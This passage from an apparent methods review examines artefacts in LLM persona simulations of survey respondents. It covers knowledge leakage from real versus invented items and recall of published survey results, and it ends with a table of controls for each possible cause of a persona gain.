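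Items with unfavourable facts seemed to show no leakage, with an average difference of only 0.08. But this average conceals opposite results. For household chemicals, where the scale asked about a documented hazard, the real items scored 0.57 points lower than their twins. For brands, where it asked whether the person would buy from the company, they scored 0.63 points higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that two influences are at work. Recognising an item as real raises its rating, whatever the facts about it, while the facts themselves push the rating up or down. If both influences are equally strong for the two kinds of item, half the sum of the two differences measures recognition and half the gap between them measures the facts:

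| | Favourable items | Unfavourable items | Recognition | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.29 | −0.57 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Brands | +0.51 | +0.63 | 0.57 | −0.06 |

On this reading, the main factor is the facts for chemicals and recognition for brands. The negative figure for recognition of chemicals suggests the assumption is only roughly right.

The low-knowledge personas suppressed most of what the models knew about the items. In one version of the experiment, the models were not told that the person was ignorant of the item. Low-knowledge personas then gave favourable real items an average rating of 3.89 and their invented twins 3.37, while an expert persona gave the same real items 5.51. The low-knowledge rating of the real items was therefore only about a quarter of the way from the rating of the invented twins to the expert's rating.

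Without human ratings, it is hard to say how much of this is a mistake. A person who has never heard of psyllium husk knows the word "husk" and might well trust it more than "humb". The items were also products, substances and organisations, not moral questions. Still, the same problem could affect questions about a little-known law or institution. It would probably make personas too alike, because the same model's knowledge shapes all their answers. Researchers could test this by asking people and personas about a real law and an invented one with similar wording.

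### Published survey results

Results from the World Values Survey and similar polls have been public for years and are widely reported online. A model asked to answer as a Portuguese woman might therefore reproduce Portuguese respondents' published answers to the same question without modelling their values.

This suspicion is reasonable, but none of the experiments described so far shows that memorised survey results caused a persona gain. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* argues that its models are unlikely to have memorised the OpinionQA results, because none of them matched the human answers especially well. This is weak evidence, since a model may have learned a figure but not use it in role-play. GPT-5.4's forecasts of national opinion, for instance, were better than its role-play.

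The election simulations offer some evidence that models don't automatically reproduce known results when they answer as personas. The 2016 and 2020 results were almost certainly in the models' training data, yet invented personas shifted the simulated votes to the left in those years, as they did in 2024. Memory of the results did not overcome this bias, but it may still have influenced the answers. The census personas named the person's state, so much of their success could come from the models' knowledge of how that state usually votes.

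Using a survey from after the model's training only partly rules out recall of published results, because old figures can predict new ones well. States vote in much the same way from one election to the next, and national values change slowly. A better test is whether the model predicts how opinion has changed since the last published survey. Another is to collect human answers to new questions. If personas help about as much on these as on similar published questions, memory is a poor explanation of the gain.

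The shuffle test rules out a memorized national average as the reason a persona fits its own respondent, but the fit could still come from memorized survey results broken down by age, religion or party.

### A control for each artefact

No single control detects every possible cause of a persona gain:

| Possible cause of the gain | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format of the persona | Put the same facts in several formats, and keep the format of the question fixed | The gain appears in only some formats |
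| Less confident probabilities | Adjust the confidence of both prompts to fit some human answers, then test on other questions | The gain disappears after the adjustment |
| Order of the options | Ask in both orders, with and without the persona | The gain depends on where the common human answer stands |
| Presence of any description | Use an irrelevant persona of equal length, such as a favourite colour | The irrelevant persona produces the same gain |
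| General accuracy unrelated to the individual | Shuffle the personas among respondents | A stranger's persona works as well as the person's own |
| A persona line close in meaning to the question (semantic anchoring) | Remove the closest lines, and compare the loss with that of a regression fitted to people's answers | The gain depends on those lines more than people's answers do |
| Details invented by a model | Run the real facts with and without the invented text, and compare invented attributes with known population figures | The gain comes from the invented text, or the attributes have the wrong frequencies |
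| Language of the question | Cross the language of the persona with that of the question, with a no-persona prompt for each question language | Translating the question produces the change without a persona |
| Familiar scenarios | Change a few words so that the person's values imply a different answer | People's answers change and the model's do not |
| Knowledge the person lacks | Pair real items with invented ones, for both people and personas | Real items change the personas' ratings more than those of people who don't know them |
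| Memory of published results | Use new questions, or predict changes since the last published survey | The gain appears only where published figures exist |
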